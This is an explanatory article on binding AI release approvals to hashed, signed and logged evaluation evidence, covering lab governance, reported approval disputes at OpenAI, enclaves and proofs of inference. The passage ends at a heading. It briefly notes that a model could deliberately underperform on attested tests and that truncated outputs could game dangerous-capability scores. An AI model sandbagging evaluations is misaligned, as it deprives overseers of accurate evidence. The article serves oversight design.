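# Tying AI Release Approvals to Evaluation Results with Cryptographic Hashes

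## How AI release approvals work, and why their timing is hard to check

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, such as whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer networks. People inside the company then decide whether the test results and planned safeguards justify releasing the model. An approval record is the signed document in which named people authorize the release. An *evidence-bound approval* is an approval record that also contains a hash of the finished evaluation results it relies on. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, so nobody can compute it until the contents are final. An approval that includes the hash therefore cannot be completed before the results are, and nobody can later attach it to different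 results.

The hash addresses a problem for people outside the company, who cannot easily check whether a safety committee saw the final test results before it approved a release. Suppose a developer releases a model on a Thursday and announces that its safety committee approved the release after reviewing the tests. A journalist asks for the record and receives a test report dated Monday, committee minutes dated Wednesday and a release notice dated Thursday. The dates are in the right order, but employees typed them into files that they can still edit. The testers may have finished on Friday. The committee may have read a draft that lacked two of the five tests, and "the evaluation report" in the minutes may mean that draft or any later version. The journalist cannot tell whether the papers are honest or were altered the following week. An honest company cannot use them to prove its honesty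 either, because a dishonest company could produce the same papers.

### Who approves a release, and on what papers

AI developers set the rules for approving a release in safety frameworks they write for themselves. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since built on these frameworks.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff run automated tests on every covered model before deployment and compile the results into a Capabilities Report. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, which makes recommendations but does not itself approve releases. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold, such as "High" capability in biology or cybersecurity. The scores inform that judgment but do not determine it, and the group can ask for deeper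 work, such as expert attempts to elicit harmful behaviour or tests by outside laboratories. If the model crosses a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report describing how severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each possibility, how well those safeguards work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, request more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose others.

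At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee makes the decision. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board may reverse them. A press statement that "the safety committee approved" would therefore describe a recommendation. An approval record would need the signature of the chief executive or designee, and would cite the group's recommendation. The chair's signature might be enough for the whole group, since the chair makes any final decision the group needs.

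OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how its practices line up with new laws, adds another document, in which the company records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning. OpenAI has also promised to document the reports that reach the group, along with the group's decision and reasons, and to publish its test results and its reasons for deploying, with redactions where it thinks them necessary. These records are sensible, but neither framework sets a deadline for finishing the justification or requires the decision-maker to identify the exact version of the reports behind the decision.

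Anthropic divides the work differently under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since July 8, 2026. The policy centres on the Risk Report, which the company publishes every three to six months and which covers the dangers of all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. In-house experts draft the report. The company collects internal criticism, and usually some from trusted outsiders, and sends everything to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. These two approve the report and make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any deployment plans that follow from it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in Anthropic's governance. Anthropic needs explicit approval from the board and the trust only when the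 case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning the argument that other developers' models already pose much of the danger.

Each Anthropic Risk Report describes the company's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication, and a new model may well come out between reports without one of its own. The officer approves deployment decisions under a separate clause of the policy, and Anthropic publishes an extra analysis if the new model is significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. An evidence-bound approval at Anthropic would have to cover the officer's decision on the particular model and cite that model's own test results, because the hash of a Risk Report written before the model existed would not prove anything about its tests.

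In the February text of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, Anthropic promised feedback on the report from "separate internal reviewers"; in the current version, it promises "comprehensive internal feedback" without specifying from whom. When Anthropic commissions a full external review, the reviewers receive the report within a week of its going to the board and the trust, normally after the two executives have approved it, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic hopes to move that review ahead of the board's. Until it does, the executives can cite the internal feedback as evidence for their approval, but not the external review. Hashing the internal feedback along with the test results would preserve the objections that the approvers had in front of them.

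The procedure in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is the least specific about who approves a release. Staff assess each new frontier model before its first external deployment. If the model stays below certain capability levels, Google DeepMind deems the risk acceptable. If it reaches one of them, staff develop safeguards and assess the remaining risk. For the higher, "critical" levels, they add a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for its intended use. Release may follow only after "the appropriate governance function", which Google DeepMind does not name, has judged the remaining risk acceptable. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis published on Substack, called the governance section thin and criticised the framework's reliance on internal judgment. The criticism seems fair, because even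 an outsider who obtained a signed approval from Google DeepMind could not tell whether the signer had the authority to give it.

On paper, all three companies test before they decide. Outsiders learn of departures from the rules when a company discloses them or when staff talk to reporters. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and, to its credit, disclosed that it had finished its latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval then in force. Some of the tests had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic (2026) keeps the disclosure on its page of policy updates, where it explains that the delay allowed better tests and that the risk was minimal. The company then lengthened the interval to six months. Nobody outside Anthropic could have discovered the delay, or could now confirm that it lasted only three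 days. Anthropic has since committed to commissioning an outside review, about once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures, but the reviewer would start from the company's own dated files.

### Three cases at OpenAI

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party for its model GPT-4o before safety testing began. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush through a new testing protocol to meet the May launch date the company's leaders had set. The testers compressed the evaluations into one week, and one of the three people said, "We basically failed at the process."

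OpenAI disputed part of this. Its spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said that the company "didn’t cut corners on our safety process", but conceded that the launch had been stressful and said OpenAI had committed to allowing more time in future. An anonymous representative of the testing team said that one week had been enough to complete the tests, although the timing was "squeezed". The team had rehearsed beforehand, lined up human evaluators in several cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyse the results. In April the representative had agreed with executives that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier iteration of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback softens the charge considerably, because OpenAI could still change which version it launched even though the date was fixed.

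An evidence-bound approval would not have revealed the party invitation, because an invitation is not an approval. A record signed at the end of that hurried week would have passed every check, since the results would have been complete, the hash correct and the signature made after both. With independent timestamps, the record could have shown roughly how long the approvers had the finished results before they signed. If they had them for only an afternoon, a board member could have asked what anyone had managed to read in that time. The record would also have shown which of the two versions of GPT-4o considered for launch the approvers had in mind.

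An earlier dispute concerned whether approvals existed at all. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises a 2025 excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, which draws on insider accounts. According to the excerpt, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint OpenAI-Microsoft safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Helen Toner, a board member, later learned that the committee had approved only one. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz returned to the episode in *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, published in the New Yorker in April 2026. According to Farrow's summary, quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Toner requested the documentation and found that "the most controversial features had not, in fact" been approved.

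The two accounts agree on the main point, but both trace back to Toner's discovery, so they are not independent, and the charge remains an allegation. The New Yorker article also draws on memos by OpenAI staff. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes Farrow and Marantz's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

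If the account is right, evidence-bound approvals would have caught this case. When every approval is a signed record, a director who is told that a committee approved three features can ask for the three records and check the signatures. Two would have been missing. Toner reached the same result by requesting documents, but that method depends on whoever answers the request. Someone under pressure could write the missing minutes that evening and date them a month back. To forge signed and logged records, they would need the committee members' secret keys, and the log would still show that the entries were added after the question. The design does not prevent anyone from telling a board something untrue, but it lets directors find out quickly if they check the records.

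Hagey's excerpt also contains the charge that Altman did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval. Signed approvals would have been little help, because there was no record to inspect and the board would not have looked for one without knowing about the test. Once the board did learn of the test, the missing record would have confirmed that no approval existed. Preventing the test would have required a release gate, which is software that blocks the deployment of a model unless a valid approval record for it exists. The gate would have had to run on the machines that served the model in India, because a gate on OpenAI's servers cannot block a copy on a partner's servers.

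Under Google DeepMind's framework, staff can skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release to a few trusted testers if the governance function accepts the risk. A company that wants its approval rule to cover small trials like the one in India has to include them explicitly.

### The cryptographic tools

The design uses five tools, all of them long in use for other purposes.

A hash function takes a file of any size and returns a string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common choice, returns 64 hexadecimal digits (the numerals 0 to 9 and the letters a to f). Small changes to the input produce a hash with no visible relation to the first. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to companies' policy pages, prints fingerprints of this length. The fingerprint of its July 21, 2026 copy of OpenAI's governance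 framework page begins 038297ec, and that of its August 11 copy begins 50490ffa, although the copies differ only by one sentence in a list of featured articles. A company could try to cheat a release approval by preparing two different results files with the same hash, one to show and one to hide. With SHA-256, the best known general method for finding such a pair needs about 2^128 attempts, which would take some ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts per second. A hash doesn't show whether a file's contents are true, because invented results can be hashed like any others.

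A hash doesn't identify anyone, so an approver adds a digital signature, a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a document and that anyone can check. In a toy version of the RSA method, the approver publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 secret. To sign a document whose hash is 4, she computes 4^7 = 16,384 and divides by 33, and the remainder, 16, is her signature. Anyone can check it by computing 16^3 = 4,096 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the same as the document's hash. If someone alters the document so that its hash becomes 5, the check still gives 4, which no longer matches. A forger could work out the secret 7 by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real RSA keys in common use run to more than 600 digits, and no publicly known method can factor them in any practical time. The signature does not show when she signed or whether she had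 read anything first.

A Merkle root is one hash that stands for many files. Take four test transcripts, A, B, C and D, and write H for the hash function. The evaluators hash each transcript, then hash the results in pairs, and then hash the pair of pairs:

H(A), H(B), H(C), H(D)
P = H(H(A) followed by H(B)), Q = H(H(C) followed by H(D))
root = H(P followed by Q)

Altering any transcript changes the root. The company can also prove that one transcript belongs to the set without revealing the rest. To do this for C, it provides C, H(D) and P. The recipient hashes C, combines that hash with H(D) to get Q, combines P with Q, and compares the result with the root in the approval. For a million transcripts, the proof contains only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

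A trusted timestamp supplies a date that does not depend on the company's clock. The company sends a hash to an outside service, which adds the current time and signs the two together. If the service signs the root above at 16:05 on a Tuesday, the four transcripts existed by then. The service never sees the transcripts, so the company can keep them confidential. The timestamp shows only the latest time the transcripts could have been created, so they might be a year old. The proof also depends on the service being honest, so a careful company would use two or more services.

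An append-only log is a record that accepts new entries but in which nobody can change or remove existing ones without detection. In the simplest form, each entry contains the hash of the one before it. Suppose entry 41 records a set of test results, entry 42 an approval and entry 43 a release. If someone rewrites entry 42, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy in entry 43, so the forger must also rewrite entry 43 and every entry after it. A company that runs its own log could do this overnight without detection, unless outsiders had already saved the latest hash, which would not match the rewritten log. Web browsers already rely on similar public logs to catch fraudulent website certificates. A log protects only the entries made in it, so it can't reveal an approval that nobody recorded.

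### The design in five steps

Put together, the tools give a procedure that a developer could add to any of the approval processes above without changing who decides.

1. Freeze the evidence. When testing ends, the evaluators close the evidence bundle, the complete set of transcripts, scores, test code, settings and written reports. Later results go into a new bundle, and nobody edits the old one.

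2. Hash it. Software lists every file in the bundle with its hash, in a document known as the manifest, and reduces the list to a single Merkle root. An outside service timestamps the root.

3. Sign an approval that contains the hash. The approval record states which model the approvers permit, by means of a hash of its exact weights (the model digest), for what use, and on the strength of which Merkle root. Each approver signs the whole record. An approver in a hurry cannot complete it early, because until the bundle is closed there is no root to enter.

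4. Log it. The company adds the signed record to an append-only log whose latest hash people outside the company also keep.

5. Release only if it checks. Before a model goes live, the release gate recomputes the model digest, finds the matching approval in the log, verifies the signatures and compares the Merkle root with the frozen bundle. Any mismatch stops the deployment. Had the developer with the Thursday launch worked this way, and had its testers really finished on Friday, the gate would have found no valid approval on Thursday and the model would have stayed where it was.

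## Fixing the evaluation evidence before anyone signs

Freezing the evidence requires first deciding when it is finished, and evaluators working towards a launch rarely reach one clean stopping point. Runs crash and restart, graders disagree about a few answers, and a draft report may circulate while the last test is still running. A workable rule is to treat the evidence as finished when every run has ended, even in an error, all scoring is complete, including any grading by people, and the lead evaluator has signed the written report. After that, any change to a file requires a new version of the whole bundle.

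Suppose that a day after the evaluators close a bundle, a grader finds twelve wrongly scored biology answers. The evaluators keep the original file unchanged and issue version 2, which contains the corrected scores, an updated report, the reason for the change and the Merkle root of version 1. An approval that cites version 1 does not carry over to version 2, so the approvers must sign again if they want to rely on the correction. The rule makes no exception for small corrections because someone would then have to decide, after seeing the results, which corrections were small.

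### What goes into the bundle

The simplest scheme would be to hash only the written report that goes to the approvers, such as OpenAI's Capabilities Report. That would establish little beyond which report they received. If the report gives a score of 3 out of 40 on biology tasks and a board member later doubts it, the company could pick 40 transcripts that match the score, because nothing in the approval record ties the figure to particular ones. The board member also can't tell whether the graders were lenient, since the report doesn't contain the answers they graded. The bundle should still include the report, because it may be the only part the approvers read, along with the other files that let someone check it.

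Most of the bundle is raw transcripts, which record every prompt and response and, in tests of AI agents, every action and what the tool returned. Each transcript needs its own score so that readers can recompute the averages. The bundle also needs the scoring code, because changing the code can change the result even when the transcripts stay the same. For example, a program that looks for one exact phrase will fail a correct answer that is worded differently. On a test of dangerous abilities, that error lowers the score, which helps a company that wants to launch. When another AI model does the grading, the bundle should include that model's version and instructions, along with some human-graded answers for comparison. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar, 2026) recommends at least 100 human-graded answers before anyone trusts an AI grader.

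The model digest ties the scores to exact weights. The elicitation settings record how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the model's abilities, including the system prompt, the tools, the time limits, any extra training and the number of attempts. Counting attempts differently is enough to change a score greatly. Wattamwar and colleagues describe an agent that scores 97% if one success in three attempts counts as a pass, but about 34% if all three must succeed. An agent that succeeds on 70% of independent attempts would produce these figures, since 1 − 0.3^3 = 0.973 and 0.7^3 = 0.343. For dangerous abilities, the higher figure is usually the relevant one, because an attacker can keep trying. Without the settings, a reader can't tell which figure the report used.

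The bundle should also include failed and abandoned runs. A run may end because of a crash or because evaluators stopped it when the score was heading the wrong way, and readers need the partial transcript and the stated reason to judge which happened. Reports from outside evaluators should be included unaltered, with those evaluators' own signatures.

### From eight files to one hash

Corvane, an invented developer, has results from five evaluations of a new model. An outside laboratory ran the fifth, which tested resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). The bundle contains eight files when Corvane's evaluators close it.

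| No. | File | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | biology | Transcripts, scores, settings, model digest |
| 2 | cyberattack | The same |
| 3 | AI research | The same |
| 4 | sabotage | The same |
| 5 | jailbreaks | The same, with the outside laboratory's report and signature |
| 6 | test code | Programs that ran and scored the tests |
| 7 | run register | Every run started, and how it ended |
| 8 | report | The in-house evaluators' signed report |

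Before hashing anything, Corvane has to decide how to encode the files as bytes, because a hash depends on the exact bytes and identical results can be encoded in several ways. One program writes a score as 0.4 and another as 0.40. Windows and Linux mark the end of a line differently, and Unicode has two ways of encoding the letter é. If Corvane exports the biology results from a database in June and again in September, the numbers may agree while the hashes differ, which looks like tampering. The safest course is to store the exact bytes that were hashed instead of exporting the results again. For files that several parties must be able to regenerate, Corvane also needs fixed rules, such as sorted field names and one way of writing each number. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme is a published set of such rules.

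The rules must also ensure that different data produce different bytes. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026), a proposed system for proving which model answered a request, specifies an encoding that marks each item with its type and length and distinguishes a missing value from a null value or empty text. In a results file, a missing score might mean that nobody ran the task, while a null score might mean that the grader crashed. Without the lengths, "ab" followed by "c" would produce the same bytes as "a" followed by "bc".

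However, tidying a file can destroy evidence. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a design that addresses this problem for grant applications, where an applicant might hide instructions to the AI reviewer in invisible text. The software hashes the original file, strips out the hidden material, hashes the cleaned version, and records anything suspicious. Corvane should likewise keep and hash the original of anything it converts, because an investigator may later want to see strange characters in a model's output.

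Corvane now hashes each file together with its position, its name and 32 random bytes, known as a salt:

h1 = H("leaf", 1, name 1, salt 1, contents of file 1), and so on up to h8

It then combines the hashes in pairs, three times over:

h12 = H("node", h1, h2), and likewise h34, h56 and h78

h1234 = H("node", h12, h34) and h5678 = H("node", h56, h78)

root = H("node", h1234, h5678)

The words "leaf" and "node" prevent anyone from presenting a pair of hashes as a file. Song builds the leaves of a similar tree from a label, a position, a salt and the encoded contents. The manifest lists the name, size and hash of each of the eight files. Corvane also writes the number eight in the approval record, because a root is always 32 bytes long and so doesn't show how many files it covers.

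The outside laboratory can now confirm that its results went into the bundle unaltered. Corvane sends it salt 5 and the hashes h6, h78 and h1234, which total 96 bytes. The laboratory hashes its own copy of file 5 with the salt, combines the result with the three hashes to compute the root, and compares that root with the one in the approval record.

A real bundle might hold a million transcripts, each in its own file. Twenty rounds of pairing cover them all, since 2^20 is 1,048,576, and each proof takes 640 bytes. An auditor who spot-checks 300 transcripts at random therefore needs less than 200 kilobytes of hashes. If 1% of the million have a visible defect, the chance that the sample includes none of those is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The auditor has to choose the sample after Corvane has committed to the root, because otherwise Corvane could clean up those 300 transcripts and leave the rest.

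The salts stop outsiders from working out a short file's contents from its hash. Suppose a file contains only a score between 0.0 and 100.0. An outsider who receives its hash as part of the proof for a neighbouring file could hash all 1,001 possible scores in a fraction of a second and see which one matches. With a salt, the outsider would also have to guess 32 random bytes, which have 2^256 possible values. Corvane discloses a salt only along with its file, and gives every file a different one, because releasing a shared salt with one file would leave all the others open to the same guessing. A million salts take up 32 megabytes, and if Corvane lost them, it could no longer prove that its own files belong to the root.

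### Formats that already exist

Corvane could borrow parts of this from in-toto, an open-source framework for documenting how people build and test software. It defines a signed test-result statement that identifies the tested item by its hash, points to the configuration, and lists the tests that passed, failed or produced warnings. A model digest fits into the first field. But pass or fail is a poor way to record a result of 3 tasks out of 40, and the standard fields have no place for transcripts, so Corvane would do better to use in-toto as the signed wrapper and put its own Merkle root inside.

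Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing tool, logs most of the information needed for files 1 to 4, including prompts, responses, tool calls, scores, model settings, and whether the run succeeded, failed or stopped early. The logs are ordinary files that can be changed, and Inspect provides functions for rewriting them because researchers often have good reason to re-score old runs. Inspect usually saves logs as compressed archives, so two logs with the same contents may have different hashes. Both problems matter little if the test software hashes each log as soon as the run ends.

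The Evaluation Context Protocol is a new standard for testing AI agents built with different software. Wattamwar and colleagues acknowledged that in August 2026 its reports were unsigned and anyone handling them could edit them. They plan to add hashes of the test definition, the agent version and the model identifiers, and to sign the report. Even a signed report would be incomplete evidence, because the protocol records which tools an agent called but not what the tools returned. It also accepts the agent's own justification in place of its raw reasoning, so that companies with secret models will take part. That compromise is reasonable for a shared standard, but a developer's own bundle should contain the full transcript.

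Of the four, the standard proposed in *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) comes closest to an evidence-bound approval. Software hashes and timestamps every document, then hashes the whole evidence bundle to get a "bundle fingerprint". It checks that the bundle contains every type of evidence the policy requires, scores the system, and assembles an audit package with the manifest, test results and decision. A signed certificate then cites the hash of that package. The typical evidence Saparning lists consists of finished documents such as model cards, red-team findings and monitoring plans, so a company could comply without hashing any transcripts. Saparning also expects the check for missing evidence to prevent "paper compliance". The check would catch a missing bias report but is unlikely to catch a fabricated one, because it covers only whether files are present, correctly hashed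 and consistent with one another.

### Omitted and invented results

The same objection applies to Corvane. If its staff fabricated forty biology transcripts, the manifest, the tree and every proof would still verify. But the staff couldn't later change those transcripts without detection, which helps if an investigator finds the real logs.

Leaving results out is easier than inventing them, since nobody has to write anything false. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the ranking site Chatbot Arena, where one leading laboratory tested 27 private versions of its models and published the top scorer. A developer testing for a dangerous ability would be tempted to report the lowest score instead. If chance makes scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest of four runs will typically be about 3 points below the true average,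 even though its transcripts are genuine.

Corvane can make omissions visible by numbering every run as it starts. Before the model receives its first prompt, the test software assigns the next number and sends an entry to the append-only log with the model digest and a hash of the settings. When the evaluators close the bundle, they must account for every number in the run register. If the log has 61 starts and the register has only 58, Corvane must explain the three missing runs. The entries must reach the outside copies of the log as they are made. Runs that bypass the software get no number, so an engineer with access to the weights could rehearse on another machine, find the settings that give a low score, and then perform a single numbered run. Corvane can restrict who may load the weights, but outsiders would have to trust that it had done so. Filing a list of planned tests in the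 log beforehand would also reveal a dropped evaluation, if someone compares the list with the bundle.

The easiest protection against invented results is to let evaluators hold their own signing keys. If the outside laboratory signs its results before sending them, Corvane can't change a figure in file 5 without invalidating the signature. Corvane could still leave the file out, so its approval rules should name the outside evaluators whose signatures a bundle must contain, and the laboratory should ask for the 96-byte proof. In-house evaluators can have keys too. A manager could still pressure them to sign something false, but without keys the manager would need only write access to a folder. Keys don't protect against an evaluator who is careless or dishonest, or who depends on Corvane for the next contract. A laboratory testing over the internet also can't be sure that it is testing the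 model Corvane means to release. If Corvane shares the weights, outsiders can rerun a sample of the tests, using methods like those in *DiFR* (2025) to allow for the small numerical differences that make exact repetition unreliable.

### Attested runs on secure hardware

With secure hardware, a reader can rely on a chip's signature as well as the evaluator's. An enclave is a protected part of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner can't read. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip. When the enclave starts, the chip hashes the software it loads and signs a statement containing the hashes, called an attestation. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. The person checking supplies a new random number for the chip to include, so an old attestation can't pass for a new one.

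In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a testing procedure on this. The developer sends an encrypted model into the enclave, and the evaluator sends encrypted test code and data. Software in the enclave decrypts and hashes the model, code and data, runs the test, and outputs an aggregate score with an attestation that binds the score to the hashes. The attestation goes into a public log. If Corvane had run its biology test this way, anyone inventing a different score would have to forge the chip's signature. The procedure releases only the aggregate score, so Corvane would also want its test code to output the Merkle root of the transcripts.

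The paper's prototype ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Running it in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), compared with $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without an enclave and $0.12 for the uncompressed model on a graphics processor (GPU). The enclave was about 48 times as expensive as the GPU. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the cost ratio between the ordinary processors and the GPU, which leaves out the added cost of the enclave. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the GPU. At these rates, a million transcripts of 2,000 tokens each would cost $116,000 and take 34 years on one enclave machine. Compression also lowered the model's accuracy on a general-knowledge test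 from 58.9% to 51.4%. This is a serious drawback for a release approval, which needs results for the model that will be released.

Most of the overhead came from running on ordinary processors, and newer systems use GPUs that have their own enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues noted in 2025 that these enclaves couldn't span several GPUs, which ruled out the largest models. Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs remove that limit. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that also encrypts the links between GPUs. Attestation takes almost no time. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured a mean of 1.16 seconds for a processor and GPU together.

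*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) extended the idea to AI agents. The system keeps a chained record of every action an agent attempts and whether the monitoring software allowed it, binds the record to a hash of the weights, and lets several regulators check the attestation independently. The measured attestation overhead was below 1%. The record would be useful in a bundle because it covers an agent's intermediate actions as well as its final answer. However, the threat model excludes attacks by someone with physical access to the machine, and a developer running tests in its own data centre has that access.

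The closest thing to a real pre-release test is a pilot by Trask and colleagues, published in November 2026. Two outside organisations tested a proprietary Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on private prompts. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) used unreleased prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. The prompts and the model were both loaded into an enclave on an Nvidia H100 GPU, so Google couldn't see the prompts and the evaluators couldn't copy the weights. A similar pilot in 2024 used only GPT-2, a tiny model, and five rows of test data. The overhead was reportedly under 5%, but that figure comes from an earlier Nvidia article and the team did not measure it. They report that the main bottleneck was the human work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code.

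An approver should know that this evaluation still required trust in Google, which had made the model, owned the cloud, and operated the services that signed and verified the attestation. AVERI couldn't inspect all the code that ran the model, and accepted this. AVERI's staff graded the outputs, so the scores depend on their signature as well as the chip's. If the developer isn't allowed to see the prompts, its approvers can't read the transcripts. The evaluator then keeps the transcripts, and the bundle can contain only their hash and the evaluator's report.

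All these systems require trust in the chip manufacturer, and Schnabl and colleagues list several published attacks on enclaves. They suggest repeating a test on hardware from different vendors, so that a forger would have to break every vendor's enclave. However, breaking any one of them would be enough to leak the model. Song points out that the approach works only on particular GPUs and doesn't cover Google's TPU chips or Amazon's Trainium.

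A genuine run can still be a bad test, because an attestation shows that the stated model and scoring rules produced an output, but not that the output is fair or correct. Bicakci makes this point about grant reviews. The chip will sign the results even if Corvane's scoring code gives every answer zero or the model deliberately underperforms. Corvane would also still need to number its runs, because it could run an attested test ten times and submit only the attestation for the best result.

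### Zero-knowledge proofs of a test run

A developer can use a cryptographic proof instead of trusting the chip manufacturer. It publishes a commitment to its weights, which works much like a hash, and then computes a proof that a given response follows from those weights and a given prompt. A zero-knowledge proof does this without revealing the weights. Attaching the proof to a transcript would show that nobody made the response up.

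Until recently this took too much computation for models of useful size, but the overhead has fallen quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) put the overhead at 70 to 95 times. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a rival system, reports that FlashProve handles a 400-billion-parameter model that uses about 16 billion parameters per token, and proves about 111 tokens a second on one H100.

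Solberg also describes limits that matter for safety tests. FlashProve works on stretches of 1,024 tokens, while an agent's transcript can be far longer. By default it checks one token per proof, and an optional mode checks every token of a reply by a looser standard. A reply that someone has cut short still passes, so in a biology test a developer could cut an answer off just before the dangerous part, get a low score, and attach a valid proof.

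Sable covers the whole reply, including the rule for when it stops. On one GPU, Solberg proved 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model, in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. That was 41 to 50 times as long as generating the tokens would take. At the same rate, a million transcripts of that length would cost about $64,000, which a large developer could easily afford, and occupy a thousand GPUs for 26 hours. The proofs would fill roughly 140 terabytes. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so for now it suits open models, or a few hundred sampled transcripts from a closed one.

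Another difficulty is that FlashProve and Sable both prove a version of the model rebuilt in whole numbers, because language models normally calculate with rounded decimals and the rounding varies slightly between machines. In tests on ordinary text, Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same most likely next token as the original 86.3% of the time. For two newer Qwen models, Sable's versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on standard knowledge and mathematics tests. Even a difference that small could move a model across a danger threshold if it was already near it, so the approvers would need results for the version that the company will serve.

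Checking only a sample of the calculation takes far less computation than proving all of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider builds a Merkle tree over all the intermediate values of a run and reveals the ones needed for a spot check. Building the tree for a 7-billion-parameter model took 5.8 milliseconds, against 388 seconds for a full proof with an older system. However, the proof discloses the weights it touches. Song combines sampling with zero knowledge and works with the model in its ordinary decimal form, but under the default settings a provider could skip almost half the calculation in every response and still pass. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the calculation takes 2,073 samples instead of 315, and makes each proof about 6.6 times as much work.

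## Signing the approval, and what the signature proves about order

Once Corvane's evaluators have closed the bundle and computed its Merkle root, the people with authority to release the model can sign a short, separate document. *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator* (2026) proposes a way to record decisions that rest partly on an AI model's output. It requires such a document to identify the evaluator, the inputs, the rules and constraints, the evidence and the permitted action by the time the decision becomes final. Corvane's document includes these items and adds an expiry date, reasons and two entries that help to date the signatures.

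| Field | Corvane's entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release permitted |
| Model digest | 9c07e1… (weights, system prompt and filters) |
| Evidence | Merkle root 5d3ab8…, bundle version 1, 8 files, SHA-256 |
| Rules applied | Corvane release policy, version 6, hash e2906f… |
| Permitted use | Corvane's own app and programming interface; no fine-tuning by customers, no copies of the weights for partners |
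| Conditions | Biology filter on for every request; outside laboratory repeats the jailbreak test within 60 days |
| Expiry | 12 May 2027, or any change to the model digest |
| Reasons | "Solved 3 of 40 biology tasks; our limit is 8. The laboratory found two working jailbreaks, and we rely on the filter to stop both. The head of security wanted two more weeks." |
| Approvers | Chief executive (key 3), head of safety (key 7), chair of the board's safety committee (key 11) |
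| Beacon pulse | 11 November 2026, 10:00 UTC, value 71f4d0… |
| Previous log entry | Entry 618, hash a80c25… |

The permitted use prevents Corvane from presenting an approval for a small trial as one for a public launch. The model digest and the expiry date prevent it from reusing an old approval for a new model. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) describes a similar precaution for AI agents that deploy software. The agent must collect signed statements from the testing, code-review and security-scanning systems. Each statement contains an expiry time and the identifier of that one deployment, so the agent can't reuse old statements.

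Conditions are harder to write well, because software can enforce only what it can check. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposed signed permissions for AI agents and deliberately limited conditions to a few kinds of check, such as equality, lists of allowed values and number ranges, so every decision has a one-line explanation. Corvane's filter condition can be written this way, but the repeat of the jailbreak test can't, because it depends on what a laboratory does in January. Corvane would do better to let the approval expire after 60 days unless the laboratory's signed result is in the log by then.

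The record should include the reasons, and any dissent, as readable text. A hash of a memo would fix the memo's wording just as firmly, but a board member reading the record couldn't learn the reasons from it.

Corvane never edits a record after signing. An approver withdraws an approval by signing a new entry that cancels it. Racioppi allows late approval in the same way. The person in charge signs a new record approving an earlier action, and the old entries stay in place. If Corvane ships an urgent patch on a Saturday and the chief executive approves it on Monday, the log will still show that the patch shipped before it was approved.

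### Who should hold the keys

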